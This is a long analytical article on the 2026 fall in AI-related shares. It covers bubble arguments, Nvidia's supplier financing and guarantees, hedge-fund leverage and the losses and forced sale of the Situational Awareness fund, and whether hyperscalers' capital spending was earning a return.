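Only Burry clearly argued that AI itself was overrated. In a post on July 10, he said developers were wrong to start with language instead of reasoning, and that larger models mainly produced more convincing text. His main example was Melville Ballard, who is said to have reasoned deeply before he learned any language. That would show that a person can reason without language, but not that a system trained on language cannot learn to reason. Paying customers also have little reason to care how a model reaches a correct answer. This argument is the weakest part of Burry's case, and his arguments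 about chip prices do not depend on it.

The DSHR's Blog post *Portents Of Doom* (2026) argued in July that AI companies had inflated demand by selling their services below cost. If so, current usage is a poor guide to what customers will buy at full price, however good the technology is.

Evidence that AI is becoming more capable counts against Burry's July 10 post but not against Grantham's argument, because Grantham already agrees that AI is a great invention and still expects its investors to lose money.

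### Prices, profits and cash

The strongest case for a bursting bubble was that share prices assumed profits that customers were not yet providing, spending had outrun the cash from operations, suppliers were financing their own customers, and the leading shares had stopped rising on good news. Only the last of these suggests that a collapse had begun, because the other three could be true for years before prices fell.

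SpaceX is the clearest example of a price based on distant profits. It listed at about 90 times its annual revenue and put its potential market at $28.5 trillion, not far below the size of the US economy. About $22.7 trillion of that was AI software for businesses. Chanos estimated that roughly $1.5 trillion of the company's value depended on businesses that did not yet exist. But SpaceX is an extreme case. Nvidia and Microsoft were already earning very large profits.

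This part of the argument would be wrong if businesses and consumers outside the AI industry began paying enough for AI to produce the profits that investors had priced into the shares. Testing it will take time, because many of those profits are not expected for years.

The evidence on cash was more mixed. BIS found that the five largest hyperscalers' AI spending was outpacing their earnings and free cash flow, and that some were borrowing to cover the difference. Oracle, for example, planned to raise $40 billion toward $70 billion of capital spending in its 2027 financial year. But Montgomery, who leans toward the bubble view, still forecasts positive combined cash flow (presumably after capital spending) for the leading AI companies, although it falls from $250 billion in early 2024 to less than $25 billion in early 2027. On these figures, spending had exceeded operating cash at some companies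 and was close to doing so for the group.

A rise in the hyperscalers' free cash flow would refute the claim if they kept building at the same pace, but not if the rise came only from spending cuts.

### How suppliers finance their customers

Suppose a chipmaker pays $100 million for new shares in a cloud company, which spends all of it on the chipmaker's chips. The chips cost $25 million to make. The chipmaker reports $100 million of sales and, before other costs, $75 million of profit. But it has $25 million less cash than it started with, because it got its $100 million back and spent $25 million making the chips. It also owns a stake in the cloud company.

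If the cloud company finds enough paying customers, the stake keeps its value and the chipmaker has made a sensible investment. If the cloud company fails, the chipmaker loses the $100 million stake, turning its $75 million profit into a $25 million loss.

The chipmaker's shareholders could lose far more. If they value the company at 30 times its profits, the $75 million profit adds $2.25 billion to its market value, although no outside customer has paid for anything yet. To earn the same profit the next year, the chipmaker has to find a customer that can pay with its own money or supply the money again.

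Critics call this circular financing. *Michael Burry's $379 Newsletter*, by Dubach, describes a memo in which Nvidia rejected the charge, saying that its investments were a small fraction of its revenue and that AI startups raised most of their money elsewhere. This defense is reasonable but incomplete, because a chipmaker's investment can also help its customer borrow. Suppose the cloud company uses the chipmaker's $100 million to persuade banks to lend it another $300 million, and buys $400 million of chips. The chipmaker has provided only a quarter of the money, but the banks might have lent nothing without that investment.

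A guarantee can have the same effect with no cash up front. On July 27, Axios' *Nvidia reignites "circular" financing concerns as it weighs OpenAI deal* (2026) described reports that Nvidia might guarantee $250 billion for a data center in Ohio that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, would use. Nvidia's shares fell about 4.5% that morning. Rooprai and Bautzer's *Nvidia to provide up to $105 billion guarantee* reported that the final guarantee, signed on August 17, was for up to $105 billion. It was meant to help the developer, SB Energy, borrow to build the data center, and Nvidia will be the only chip supplier for the first phase.

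Accounts differ on what the guarantee covers. Hong (2026), in *OpenAI data center deal with Nvidia comes in $145 billion lower*, says it supports some lease and power payments, as well as the value of parts of the site, if OpenAI defaults. The Next Web's *Nvidia is not backing OpenAI’s rent. It is backing the buildings* says it does not cover the rent. Either way, the guarantee takes effect only as buildings are finished, and the first are due in 2028, so the deal cannot explain the profits Nvidia had already reported by the summer of 2026.

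A week before signing it, Nvidia had announced a plan with six financial firms to raise more than $500 billion from outside investors for AI computing. Nvidia's Jensen Huang said demand from AI developers, cloud companies and governments was real. Burry saw the plan as a sign of desperation and compared it with the lending before 2008, because it would turn chips into financial assets much like mortgages. The technology writer Ed Zitron called it a cleverer form of supplier financing than network equipment makers had used in the dot-com era, since Nvidia was not acting as the bank itself.

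Zitron's point affects who would bear the losses, because outside money protects Nvidia but spreads the risk to investors who may understand it less well. Hong notes that staff at the US securities regulator concluded in July that some data center debt was exempt from a rule requiring those who package loans for sale to keep part of the risk. Congress introduced that rule after the 2008 crisis, so Burry's comparison has some basis, though it does not show that the loans are bad.

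By August 21, Burry was claiming that Nvidia's future revenue was "majority financed in a circular arrangement" (Moadel, 2026, *Michael Burry Says the AI Buildout Is Repeating 2008*). BIS supports a weaker claim. It found that circular deals and data centers that outside firms build and lease to hyperscalers together made up a sizeable share of the industry's financing and expected revenue, and that companies disclosed the terms poorly.

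Lenders had become more nervous too. The cost of insuring Nvidia's debt against default more than doubled between late May and mid-August, to about $80,000 a year for every $10 million of debt. That is 0.8% a year, so investors still considered a default unlikely.

The supplier-financing claim would be much less plausible if Nvidia's sales kept growing while its investments and guarantees shrank, or if its customers' accounts showed that they were paying for most of their chips with money from their own users.

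### Good news and falling shares

Alphabet's fall after its record profit in July was the best example of a leading share that no longer rose on good news. Micron, another example, had signed customers to contracts that typically lasted five years and included advance payments, which should have made its future profits more certain. But The Star's *Burry’s take on memory chipmakers is spot on* (2026) reported that its share price fell from 11 times expected earnings in late June to seven times in early July. Higher profit forecasts may explain some of that drop.

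This part of the case would fail if leading AI shares rose on strong results and kept their gains. Microsoft and Amazon rose sharply on their results at the end of July, and US chip shares had their best day since April 2025 on July 30. But Nvidia was heading for a sixth straight daily loss on August 21, just before its results. Investors were still rewarding some good news, so the evidence in August did not show that a general collapse was under way.

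### Large profits as a reply

The main reply to the critics was that the leading AI companies were highly profitable, unlike many internet companies in 2000. Jerome Powell, while chair of the Federal Reserve, said that the AI companies "actually have earnings". The asset manager BlackRock made a similar argument, according to the Miami Herald's *Wall Street veteran warns of epic stock market crash*. Nvidia's last results before the sell-off supported this argument, with revenue up 85% from a year earlier.

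Chanos's remark about "CapEx boom output" was one answer, and it describes something like the earnings bubble that Oppenheimer of Goldman Sachs thought possible. Grantham (2026) had made the related point in *Valuing AI* in January that investors in 1929 and 2000 also paid high multiples of record profits, as if those profits were permanent. Burry thought the profits were also overstated, estimating that large cloud companies would understate depreciation, the yearly charge for equipment wearing out or becoming obsolete, by about $176 billion from 2026 to 2028. Nvidia replied that its customers were still heavily using chips it had released in 2020.

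The critics' answer is stronger for the chipmakers than for Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta, which earn much of their money from software, advertising and shopping. Those businesses would survive an AI bust, although their shareholders would still have paid for the data centers.

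## The case that crowded trades and borrowed money drove the fall

Many hedge funds, which are lightly regulated funds for institutions and wealthy investors, had borrowed money to buy the same AI shares. A modest fall in prices could therefore force them to sell at the same time, pushing prices down much further. This is one explanation of the July fall, and it does not depend on a forecast of what AI companies will earn.

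Vuk Vukovic, chief investment officer at the fund manager Oraclum Capital, called the drop on July 29 "completely unwarranted" and said something else had to be behind it, according to NDTV's *He Was Called The "Nostradamus" Of AI, Then His Fund Lost Billions*. The next day, reporters revealed that Situational Awareness, a large AI hedge fund, had been selling shares to satisfy its banks, and Vukovic thought this was the cause. But the Fed's three dissents and a jump in the oil price also came on July 29, so he was too quick to rule out ordinary causes.

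### How a falling price forces a fund to sell

A fund's leverage is the value of its holdings divided by the money that belongs to its investors. A fund that borrows to buy shares usually gets the loan from a prime broker, a bank that lends to hedge funds and handles their trades, and the shares serve as security. When the shares fall, the loan stays the same size, so the bank has less protection. The bank can then make a margin call, a demand that the fund add cash or sell assets. A fund with no spare cash has to sell, even if its manager thinks the shares are cheap.

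A hypothetical fund has $10 billion of its own money, borrows $15 billion and invests the full $25 billion in AI shares. The table shows what happens if the shares fall by 15% and the fund then sells enough of them to return to its original leverage.

| Invented example | Shares | Debt | Own money | Leverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the fall | $25bn | $15bn | $10bn | 2.5 |
| After a 15% fall | $21.25bn | $15bn | $6.25bn | 3.4 |
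| After selling about $5.6bn of shares | about $15.6bn | about $9.4bn | $6.25bn | 2.5 |

A 15% fall has cost the fund 37.5% of its own money and raised its leverage, even though the fund borrowed nothing more. Selling raises cash to repay debt but does not recover any of the loss.

The amount the fund has to sell equals its loss multiplied by one less than its leverage, here $3.75 billion × 1.5. A fund with the same $10 billion but leverage of 4 would hold $40 billion of shares, lose $6 billion and have to sell $18 billion. A fund without debt would not have to sell anything. A few heavily indebted funds can therefore add more to a fall in prices than a much larger number of funds with little debt.

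The sales can also cause another margin call. If they push prices down another 5%, the hypothetical fund loses about $780 million more and has to sell a further $1.2 billion of shares. Other funds that own the same shares also lose money, and some get margin calls from their own banks.

Short positions can make this worse, because they lose money when prices rise. Suppose the invented fund had also shorted $5 billion of software shares, and these rose 15% while its AI shares fell 15%. It would lose another $750 million, leaving it with $5.5 billion of its own money. To restore its old proportions, it would have to sell $7.5 billion of AI shares, up from $5.6 billion, and buy back $3 billion of software shares. These trades would push AI shares down and software shares up, adding to the losses on its remaining positions.

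Funds that owned chip shares and had shorted software lost on both positions in July, because chip shares fell while software shares rose. Short positions normally protect a fund because they gain when the whole market falls.

Many funds held this combination because they followed the momentum trade, buying recent winners and shorting recent losers. Momentum managers look at the same price history, so they end up in the same positions without coordinating. In the first half of 2026 they bought chip and memory shares and shorted software.

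Some funds sell after a fall even if no bank has made a margin call. Snider of Goldman Sachs had described managers doing this when prices swing violently. Many computer-driven funds do it automatically because their models are set to keep risk at a fixed level, as Finimize's *AI Trade Unwind Hands Quant Funds Their Worst Run Since August* (2026) explains. If daily price swings double, such a fund has to cut its holdings by about half.

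### How crowded the trade had become

Goldman Sachs is a prime broker to many hedge funds, so it can see what they buy and sell. Its data showed crowding well before July. In May, the Miami Herald's *Hedge fund tech positions hover near record highs, Goldman Sachs says* reported that funds had just bought technology shares at the fastest pace in nearly three months. Later that month, Fortune (2026) reported that hedge funds' net leverage, which counts their holdings minus their short positions, was at the 85th percentile for the past five years. The funds also broadly agreed that software was a poor investment, and both hedge funds and mutual funds had even reduced their holdings of Microsoft.

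In the second quarter, the overlap between hedge funds' favorite holdings reached a record, and technology companies made up 14 of the 20 shares that gained the most hedge fund ownership, according to Hedgeweek's *Hedge funds suffer historic July setback as AI trade unravels*. The popular AI shares produced large profits that quarter, but the overlap also meant that if these funds needed to sell, many of the usual buyers would be selling too.

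### The rise of Situational Awareness

The best-known casualty was Situational Awareness, the fund that Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher in his mid-20s, started in July 2024. A month earlier he had published a 165-page essay of the same name, which argued that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work, could arrive within years. Aschenbrenner had never managed money, but he reportedly raised $225 million from backers including Patrick and John Collison, the founders of the payments company Stripe (Son 2026, *How Leopold Aschenbrenner built a $45 billion AI hedge fund*, CNBC).

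The fund bet that more powerful AI would need far more chips, memory, data centers and electricity, and that the companies supplying them would profit. Fortune (2025) called the fund the financial-market expression of faith in artificial general intelligence. Its early investments went well beyond chipmakers. *Why Leopold Aschenbrenner’s AI hedge fund is betting big on power companies* (Sharon Goldman, 2026) also describes its investments in Bitcoin miners, some of which were converting their sites to host AI computers.

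The fund returned 439% in the first half of 2026, according to The Decoder. Many people online followed the fund's quarterly filings for ideas about what to buy, so some of the crowding in these shares probably came from imitation.

By March the fund's largest holdings included Micron, Sandisk, and the AI computing companies CoreWeave and Nebius. It then bought much more of the memory makers. On June 30 its Micron and Sandisk positions together were worth more than $11 billion, according to Richmond (2026), in *Situational Awareness' 13F Reveals an $11 Billion AI Bet That Unraveled*. He compared the prices of its holdings on June 30 and July 29:

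| Company | Business | Fall |
|---|---|---|
| Sandisk | Flash memory | 55% |
| Bloom Energy | Fuel cells for on-site power | 46% |
| Micron | Memory chips | 36% |
| TSMC | Chip manufacturing | 22% |
| S&P 500, for comparison | Large US companies | 2% |

If the fund still owned all its Micron and Sandisk shares on July 29, those two positions alone had lost $4 billion to $6 billion, depending on how much of each it held. CoreWeave and Nebius had both fallen more than 35% during the month. The fund also owned SK Hynix shares, which had slumped with the rest of the Korean market on July 28.

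Aschenbrenner expected AI to destroy much of the software business, so the fund shorted software companies. Faber (2026) named Adobe as one of them in *Star AI investor Leopold Aschenbrenner is unwinding trades after steep losses*, the first CNBC report on the fund's troubles. The Free Press (2026) named Salesforce and Intuit, and said the software shares rose about as much as the AI shares fell, which was mostly over 30%. That may be true of particular companies but seems too high for the group, since MSCI found that software application shares gained only 11% over five weeks. Even an 11% gain meant both halves of the fund's strategy were losing money at once.

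### The margin calls and the sale to Citadel

Banks had helped the fund grow. Its prime brokers included Goldman Sachs, JPMorgan and Bank of America, and some firms offered to lend it four to five times its capital. Barclays turned the fund down because it was so heavily exposed to one sector, NDTV reported.

The fund was still seeking money as prices fell. In a July 24 letter, Aschenbrenner told investors that it looked like a particularly good time to add more, according to AsiaOne's *Gen Z AI star Leopold Aschenbrenner's $57b hedge fund faces meltdown* (2026). Within days, the banks were demanding more security for their loans. The fund sold shares to meet these margin calls, and the sales lowered the prices of the shares it still held.

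Other traders made this worse. *The power couple of AI is getting married in Carmel* (Roytburg, 2026) recounts a Wall Street Journal report that rivals worked out what the fund owned and shorted those shares, expecting it to have to sell. Aschenbrenner compared the situation to a bank run. The comparison fits because a trader who expects a forced sale has a reason to sell first, whatever the shares are worth in the long run. It also helps Aschenbrenner by putting some of the blame on other people.

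On Wednesday, July 29, the fund was trying to sell whatever it could. It offered investors $3.5 billion of its stake in Anthropic, the AI company that makes Claude, but the deal fell through. The fund's prime brokers were also marketing a package of its shares and short positions. Several trading firms looked at the portfolio, and Citadel, the hedge fund firm run by Ken Griffin, agreed to buy most of the listed shares just before the market opened on Thursday.

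Citadel bought shares from Situational Awareness at more than 10% below the market price. Wallstreetcn, citing the Financial Times, put the sale at about $16 billion of shares. If that was their market value, the discount alone cost the fund at least $1.6 billion. The original Wall Street Journal report, *Citadel Buys Situational Awareness’s Stock Portfolio After Big Losses in AI* (Zuckerman, Rudegeair and Gardizy, 2026), adds that Citadel bought only the shares the fund had financed with debt. The fund kept the rest, along with its private investments, including Anthropic.

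That evening Aschenbrenner told investors in a letter that the fund had lost 67% in July and had removed all its leverage. Sen and Saini (2026) of Reuters, who saw the letter, reported that he remained very optimistic about the portfolio and thought the businesses behind it were getting stronger. He may have been right about the businesses, but a manager who borrows this much can be forced to sell the shares before the profits arrive.

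Cliff Asness, who runs the investment firm AQR, joked to The Free Press that "You never go full Kelly". The Kelly formula gives the bet size that makes wealth grow fastest over time for someone who knows the true odds. For shares, the leverage it gives is roughly the expected yearly return above the cost of borrowing, divided by the square of the shares' volatility. Suppose an investor expects AI shares to return 30% a year more than the loan costs, with volatility of 60%. The formula gives 0.30 ÷ 0.36, or about 0.8, so the investor would put about 80% of their money into the shares and borrow nothing. At the same volatility, leverage of 3 would require an expected extra return of 108% a year.

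### How large the fund was

Reports differed widely on the fund's size. Son put its assets at $45 billion at their peak in early July and about $10 billion after the sale. A day earlier, Faber had called it a $24 billion fund, while Zuckerman and colleagues wrote that it had amassed well over $20 billion. These figures are consistent if the $45 billion included everything the fund had bought with borrowed money.

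The fund lost 67% in July and ended the month with about $10 billion and no debt. Leaving aside any money that investors added or withdrew, it must have started July with about $30 billion of its own ($10 billion ÷ 0.33). The other $15 billion would then have been borrowed money. No report sets out the accounts in this way, so the table is an estimate:

| Estimated, in billions | Own money | Debt | Total assets |
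|---|---|---|---|
| Start of July | $30 | $15 | $45 |
| Just before the sale | $10 | $15 | $25 |
| After the sale | $10 | $0 | $10 |

The estimated $25 billion before the sale is close to Faber's $24 billion, and a $16 billion sale would have raised roughly enough to repay $15 billion of debt. One of Son's sources said private companies made up about a third of the holdings just before the sale. On these figures, the fund had only about $17 billion in the stock market against $15 billion of debt. The estimate leaves out the fund's short positions and any shares it sold earlier in July.

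The fund's investors would therefore have lost about $20 billion in July. The Free Press reported a loss of roughly $35 billion, but that figure is the fall in total assets and seems to include the debt the fund repaid.

The estimate also implies leverage of about 1.5 in early July, rising to 2.5 as prices fell. The Journal reported that the fund had borrowed three to four dollars for every dollar of capital. That can't have been true of the whole portfolio, because a 25% fall would then have wiped the fund out, and its main holdings fell much further. The Journal's figure may describe only the shares the fund bought with debt, or the most that banks were willing to lend.

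*Every Position in Leopold Aschenbrenner's Q1 2026 13F* (2026) lists $13.68 billion of positions from his fund's regulatory filing for the end of March. Of that, $8.46 billion was the value of shares covered by put options, which gain when a share price falls. The fund would have paid much less than that for the options themselves. Most of them were bets against large chip companies, so even this very optimistic investor was betting against part of the AI boom in the spring.

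Hedgeweek's *Situational Awareness loses 65% in Q3 after leveraged AI bets unravel* (2026) reported in November that the fund had lost 65% after fees in the third quarter but was still up 88.5% for the year through September. Those figures are consistent with a first-half gain of 439%. An investor who put in $100 at the end of June had $35 at the end of September and would need a gain of 186% to get back to $100.

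The fund's gain for the year is a poor guide to how most of the money invested in it did. Fortune described it as a $1.5 billion fund in October 2025, and a 439% return would have increased that to only about $8 billion. Much of the estimated $30 billion therefore probably came from people who invested later, many of whom will have lost money.

Aschenbrenner promised to be more careful about catastrophic losses, but he kept investing in AI. By August 6 the fund had already made a new $400 million bet, according to *Leopold Aschenbrenner's AI fund lost most of its value* (Stanciuc, 2026). The third-quarter figures do not cover October, when AI shares fell again.

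### What other hedge funds did in July

Situational Awareness was far too small to bring down the whole sector. Nvidia alone was worth over 100 times the fund's assets at their peak. Forced sales by one fund could move the shares of a smaller company such as Bloom Energy a lot, but a general fall in chip shares needed many sellers.

Goldman's data show that hedge funds were selling heavily before the worst days of July. By about July 20, they had been net sellers of US technology shares in six of the previous eight weeks, and since early June they had reduced their exposure by around 10% of its market value, according to Hedgeweek's *Hedge funds slash US technology exposure as AI trade unwind accelerates*. This was the largest reduction since Goldman's records began more than a decade earlier. By then the bank also saw signs that some investors were giving up, according to the Chinese technology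 news site TMTPost.

The bank later described July as "one of the sharpest hedge fund de-grossing episodes of the past decade". De-grossing means reducing both holdings and short positions, as the invented fund does when it sells AI shares and buys back software shares.

Some headlines, such as International Business Times' *Goldman Sachs Says Hedge Funds Had Their Worst Underperformed* (2026), overstated how badly the funds had done. In Goldman's report, a basket of the shares that hedge funds most like to own had its worst month against the S&P 500 in more than 20 years, as Deep News' *Goldman Sachs Reveals Hedge Funds Suffered Record Underperformance Against S&P 500* explains further down. The funds also held other shares and short positions, so their own losses were much smaller.

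The main index of HFR, which compiles hedge fund returns, fell 1.1% in July, and funds trading mainly in shares lost 1.85% on average. The worst tenth of all funds lost 12.5%, while the best tenth gained 7.6%. *Hedge Funds Suffer in July* (Lambert, 2026) reports that technology funds had their largest decline since 2008. These returns suggest that severe losses were concentrated in a minority of funds. A fund that loses 2% in a month rarely faces a severe margin call, so many managers probably sold to reduce risk, not because a bank forced them to.

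Goldman's figures cover only the bank's own clients, as *Hedge Funds Return to Buying U.S. Stocks for the First Time* (2026) points out, and record what funds traded but not why. A fund that sold Micron to repay a loan looks the same in them as one that had lost faith in AI. Goldman also lent to Situational Awareness and helped to market its shares. *Global Hedge Funds Rotate from AI Infrastructure to AI Monetization in July* (2026) describes a similar retreat, in which investors trimmed leveraged positions in chip shares and more funds bought Amazon and Tesla.

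### The rebound and the return of the buyers

If forced selling pushes prices down, they should recover when it ends. The timing at the end of July fits this well. Citadel took over the shares before the market opened on July 30, the companies in the portfolio rose once the news was out, and US chip shares had their best day in over a year.

But Microsoft's strong results had come out the evening before, which gave investors a good reason to buy AI shares even if no fund had been in trouble. The two causes arrived within hours of each other, so the size of the rebound does not show how much of the fall came from forced selling.

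Funds were also buying back short positions, and Situational Awareness had none left by July 30. Hedge funds had reduced their bets against exchange-traded funds, which hold baskets of shares, for six weeks in a row, including the week that ended on July 31, according to Goldman data that Wallstreetcn reported on August 17. Short sellers push prices up when they buy back shares, even if they don't believe in the companies, so some of the early recovery was probably mechanical, like the fall.

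The buying in mid-August looked different. Hedge funds bought US shares every day in the week before August 17, at the second-fastest pace in a year. In individual stocks, they spent about $7.60 on new holdings for every dollar spent buying back shorts. Software was an exception, because news of a takeover of Workday, which makes personnel software, caused a rush to close bets against software stocks as a whole.

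By then, chip shares made up 10.4% of the funds' net holdings, down from a peak of 14.1% but up from 6.8% at the start of the year. Goldman's Lin had given higher percentages in July, apparently on a different basis, but they followed the same pattern. Most of the funds that sold had therefore kept a larger stake in chips than they had in January, which would be odd if they had decided the AI boom was over.

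Citadel's sales are good evidence that the distress itself lowered prices in July. Within three weeks, Citadel had shed more than 80% of the risk it had taken on, while the shares it was selling continued to rise, according to Bawa (2026), in *Citadel Bought Situational Awareness's Book "With Conviction"*. Many of the same shares had slumped in July, when a desperate owner was selling them. Citadel could choose when to sell, and no bank was pressing it, though it also had the advantage of selling after strong company results.

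### What forced selling does not explain

Prices had to fall before anyone received a margin call. In June, when chip shares were still near their records, Goldman Sachs reported that some hedge funds were already taking profits in them. Those funds chose to sell after large gains, and they were worried about inflation and interest rates. CXMT's stock market debut and Alphabet's higher spending plans later gave investors reasons to doubt the profits of memory makers and cloud companies. Borrowed money doesn't explain these doubts, though it can turn a small fall into a large one.

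The timing of the funds' retreat also fits poorly with this explanation. Finimize reported that hedge funds' overall leverage had fallen to its lowest level in a year by July 8, three weeks before the Nasdaq's low. If hedge funds' debt had been the main problem, the worst should arguably have been over by then. One answer is that the remaining debt was held by vulnerable investors. Situational Awareness was still heavily exposed, and Goldman noted that individual investors in South Korea were using a lot of borrowed money, which would help explain the Kospi's crash on July 28.

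The rise in software shares fits more than one explanation too. Funds that had to close their short positions would have pushed these shares up. But investors who had become less confident about AI might have bought them because they saw AI as less of a threat to software companies.

Forced selling also doesn't show whether prices before July were justified, because borrowed money can push prices up as well as down. If the invented fund's $25 billion of shares gain 15%, its own money grows to $13.75 billion. It can then borrow to buy another $5.6 billion of shares without increasing its leverage, the same amount it had to sell after a 15% fall. Funds that bought AI shares with debt in the spring would therefore have helped push prices up, and some of the July fall may only have reversed that rise.

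Both optimists and critics can accept this account. Lin could see the selling as a healthy reset because he thought demand for AI was sound, while someone who shared Burry's view could see the same sales as the first stage of a collapse. Forced selling helps explain how fast the market fell and which shares fell most, but their value depends on what the data centers earn.

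## Whether the spending was earning a return

Optimists emphasized the growth of the cloud businesses of Microsoft, Amazon and Alphabet, which ranged from 37% to 82% in the second quarter of 2026. All three also made large profits. Critics emphasized that these companies and Meta together spent about 96% of the cash from their operations on buildings and equipment.

A data center earns a return if customers pay more over its life than it costs to build, run and finance. In the summer of 2026, much of the new capacity was too recent for anyone to know whether it would, and some was still under construction. Investors had to judge from quarterly profits, which depend partly on how long the companies expect their buildings and chips to last.

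### How much the companies planned to spend

Amazon and Alphabet raised their 2026 capital spending plans when they published results in July, and Meta raised the bottom of its range. Microsoft's forecast fell, but only because of an accounting change.

| Company | Plan for 2026 before the results | Plan after the results |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | about $200bn | about $220bn |
| Alphabet | $180bn–$190bn | $195bn–$205bn |
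| Microsoft | about $190bn | about $175bn |
| Meta | $125bn–$145bn | $130bn–$145bn |
| Total | $695bn–$725bn | $720bn–$745bn |

If Microsoft had kept its old accounting, the new total would have been as high as $760 billion.

TrendForce's estimates of $886.7 billion for 2026 and about $1.3 trillion for 2027 cover these four companies and five others. Subhani lists the five as Oracle and the Chinese companies ByteDance, Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu. The first four companies' own plans add up to more than 80% of TrendForce's 2026 figure. The comparison is rough because TrendForce counts AI infrastructure, while Amazon's plan also includes things like warehouses.

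Higher spending does not always buy more computing. Fortune (2026) reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told investors the extra $20 billion was due to higher memory costs. Memory makers gain, but Amazon has to charge its customers more or accept a lower return on each data center.

### The second-quarter results

The table shows the revenue most closely tied to AI at each company, along with its spending and cash. All the figures are for the three months to June 30.

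| Company | Revenue growth | Capital spending | Free cash flow | Share price after the results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Azure cloud, 43% | $41.0bn | $19.6bn | up 7.8% after hours |
| Amazon | AWS cloud, 37% | $54.2bn | –$7.7bn | up 9.4% after hours |
| Alphabet | Google Cloud, 82% | $44.9bn | –$5.9bn | worst day of the year |
| Meta | Whole company, 28% | $31.1bn | $0.8bn | down 4.2% after hours |

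The four companies' combined free cash flow was about $7 billion, down from roughly $40 billion a year earlier.

Microsoft was the only one with plenty of cash left over. Microsoft (2026) reported revenue of $90.0 billion and operating income of $40.6 billion, both up 18%. Annual revenue from Azure, its service for renting out computing, passed $100 billion for the first time. On the earnings call, finance chief Amy Hood said that customers still wanted more capacity than Microsoft could supply, and that the company had quickly sold the extra capacity it brought online during the quarter. Free cash flow still fell 23%, according to Rivkin's brokerage note *Microsoft Corporation (MSFT:NASDAQ)*.

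Microsoft's full-year accounts show that its new cloud business is profitable, but less so than the old. Revenue at Intelligent Cloud, the division that includes Azure, rose by $31.5 billion to $137.8 billion, while the division's direct costs rose by $17.7 billion (Microsoft, 2026). Each extra dollar of revenue therefore came with about 56 cents of extra direct cost, whereas direct costs the year before averaged 38 cents per dollar of revenue. Operating income still rose 28% because Microsoft held down other expenses.

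Amazon (2026), by contrast, reported that AWS, its cloud division, had its fastest growth in 18 quarters and that the division's operating income rose from $10.2 billion to $16.6 billion, or from 33% to 39% of its revenue. AWS's AI business had reached more than $25 billion in annualized revenue and was at least doubling each year. The annualized total for AWS was $169 billion, so most of its revenue came from other kinds of computing.

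Amazon's free cash flow was –$7.6 billion over 12 months, though some press reports gave the figure without stating the period. The figure for the quarter alone was almost the same, at –$7.7 billion, because in the previous nine months Amazon had produced about as much cash as it spent.

Google Cloud grew fastest. According to Alphabet (2026), Google Cloud's revenue rose 82% to $24.8 billion, with strong demand for both AI services and AI computing, and its operating income more than tripled to $8.8 billion. The news site BTW Media called this the clearest evidence that demand was turning into profit. It also noted that Alphabet records a separate $5.8 billion loss, mostly from shared AI research, that it does not charge to the cloud division. Google Cloud would look less profitable if it bore some of that cost.

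Alphabet's capital spending doubled in a year and exceeded its operating cash flow for the quarter, although its free cash flow over 12 months was still $53.3 billion. Morningstar's *Alphabet earnings* predicted more quarters of negative free cash flow but said investors should pay more attention to the "real returns" in cloud computing and advertising.

Meta was the hardest to judge because it had no cloud business selling computing to outside customers. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, hinted at one but would not give details. AI therefore had to pay for itself mainly by improving Meta's advertising, and nobody outside the company could tell how much advertising it would have sold without AI. Meta showed 14% more ads and charged 12% more for each (Meta, 2026), a very good result for a company of its size. But its costs rose 55% and its operating income fell 8%. Without $3.6 billion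 of legal and severance charges, operating income would have risen about 9%, still far less than revenue did.

Meta had spent $50.9 billion by the end of June. To meet its plan, it needed to spend $39 billion to $47 billion in each of the next two quarters, while its operations were producing about $32 billion. Fortune (2026) concluded that Meta had probably seen its last quarter of positive free cash flow for the year. Meta had already started borrowing to cover the difference.

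### Profits from investments

Alphabet's record profit of $112.2 billion came mostly from shares it owned in other companies. Those shares gained about $99 billion in the quarter, largely because of Alphabet's stake in SpaceX (Ortutay, 2026, *Alphabet's SpaceX stake fuels a $98 billion gain, beating estimates*). Without the gain, Alphabet's profit would have been about $35 billion, slightly less than Microsoft's.

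Amazon's net income also more than tripled, to $62.6 billion, but that included $53.4 billion of other income before tax, mainly from its investments in Anthropic. *Amazon postQ* (Sapariya, Ambhore and Savla, 2026) warned that this made the company's earnings per share look unusually strong compared with forecasts. Microsoft gained only $3.2 billion on its Anthropic stake.

Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft together reported about $156 billion of investment gains, more than the roughly $128 billion of combined operating income at all four companies. A company can sell investments at a profit and use the money to build data centers. But investment gains do not measure what existing data centers earn, and they can disappear if the investments lose value. SpaceX's shares continued to fall after June 30, so Alphabet had probably lost some of its gain by early August.

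### SpaceX and Nvidia

SpaceX's results of August 4 beat forecasts, but its shares fell. Its capital spending for the quarter was more than $18 billion, well above what analysts expected, and most of it went on computing for SpaceXAI, its AI division, which was making steep losses. SpaceX was spending more than half as much as Meta, without an advertising business like Meta's to pay for it.

Nvidia's results on August 26 were a weaker test of returns, because its sales are largely other companies' capital spending. If a cloud company buys $1 billion of chips and never finds customers to use them, Nvidia still records $1 billion of revenue. Strong sales in August could show that the build-out was continuing, but evidence of a return had to come from the companies that bought the chips.

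### Whether investors were rewarding returns

Wilson of Morgan Stanley thought investors had begun to distinguish between companies by their results. "The market is no longer rewarding AI investment on faith alone," he said in early August. SpaceX fits this view, as does Meta's fall, since Meta's costs had risen sharply and its profits had fallen.

Amazon and Alphabet fit this pattern less well. Amazon's revenue beat forecasts by about 2% (Axios, *Amazon revenue soars as AI investments pay off*, 2026), as did Alphabet's (Kataria, *Alphabet postQ*, 2026). Both companies raised their spending plans by $15 billion or more, and both had negative free cash flow. Google Cloud grew more than twice as fast as AWS, and its profit margin improved more. Yet Amazon's shares rose sharply, while Alphabet's had their worst day of the year.

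The timing probably explains part of the difference. Alphabet reported on July 22, when hedge funds were selling AI shares heavily. Amazon reported on July 30, just after Citadel had bought the Situational Awareness portfolio and chip shares had rebounded. Alphabet had also sold new shares in June to help pay for its data centers, which may have made its investors more sensitive to another increase in spending.

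Surprises explain the rise in Microsoft's shares better than returns on its spending do. Azure grew 43%, when analysts had expected 40% (Foley, 2026), and Microsoft forecast 45% for the next quarter, when the average forecast was 41.4%. Its shares had lost a fifth of their value in 2026 before the results, according to interactive investor's *ii view* (2026), so investors were not expecting much.

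Microsoft had not become more careful about spending, which is a problem for Wilson's explanation that investors liked its restraint. The company kept its underlying plan for 2026, expected capital spending to rise again in the year to June 2027, and forecast more than $50 billion for the next quarter alone, up from $41 billion. Its 2026 forecast had dropped by $15 billion because of a change in accounting, so any investors who bought the shares because of the drop were not responding to a cut in planned spending.

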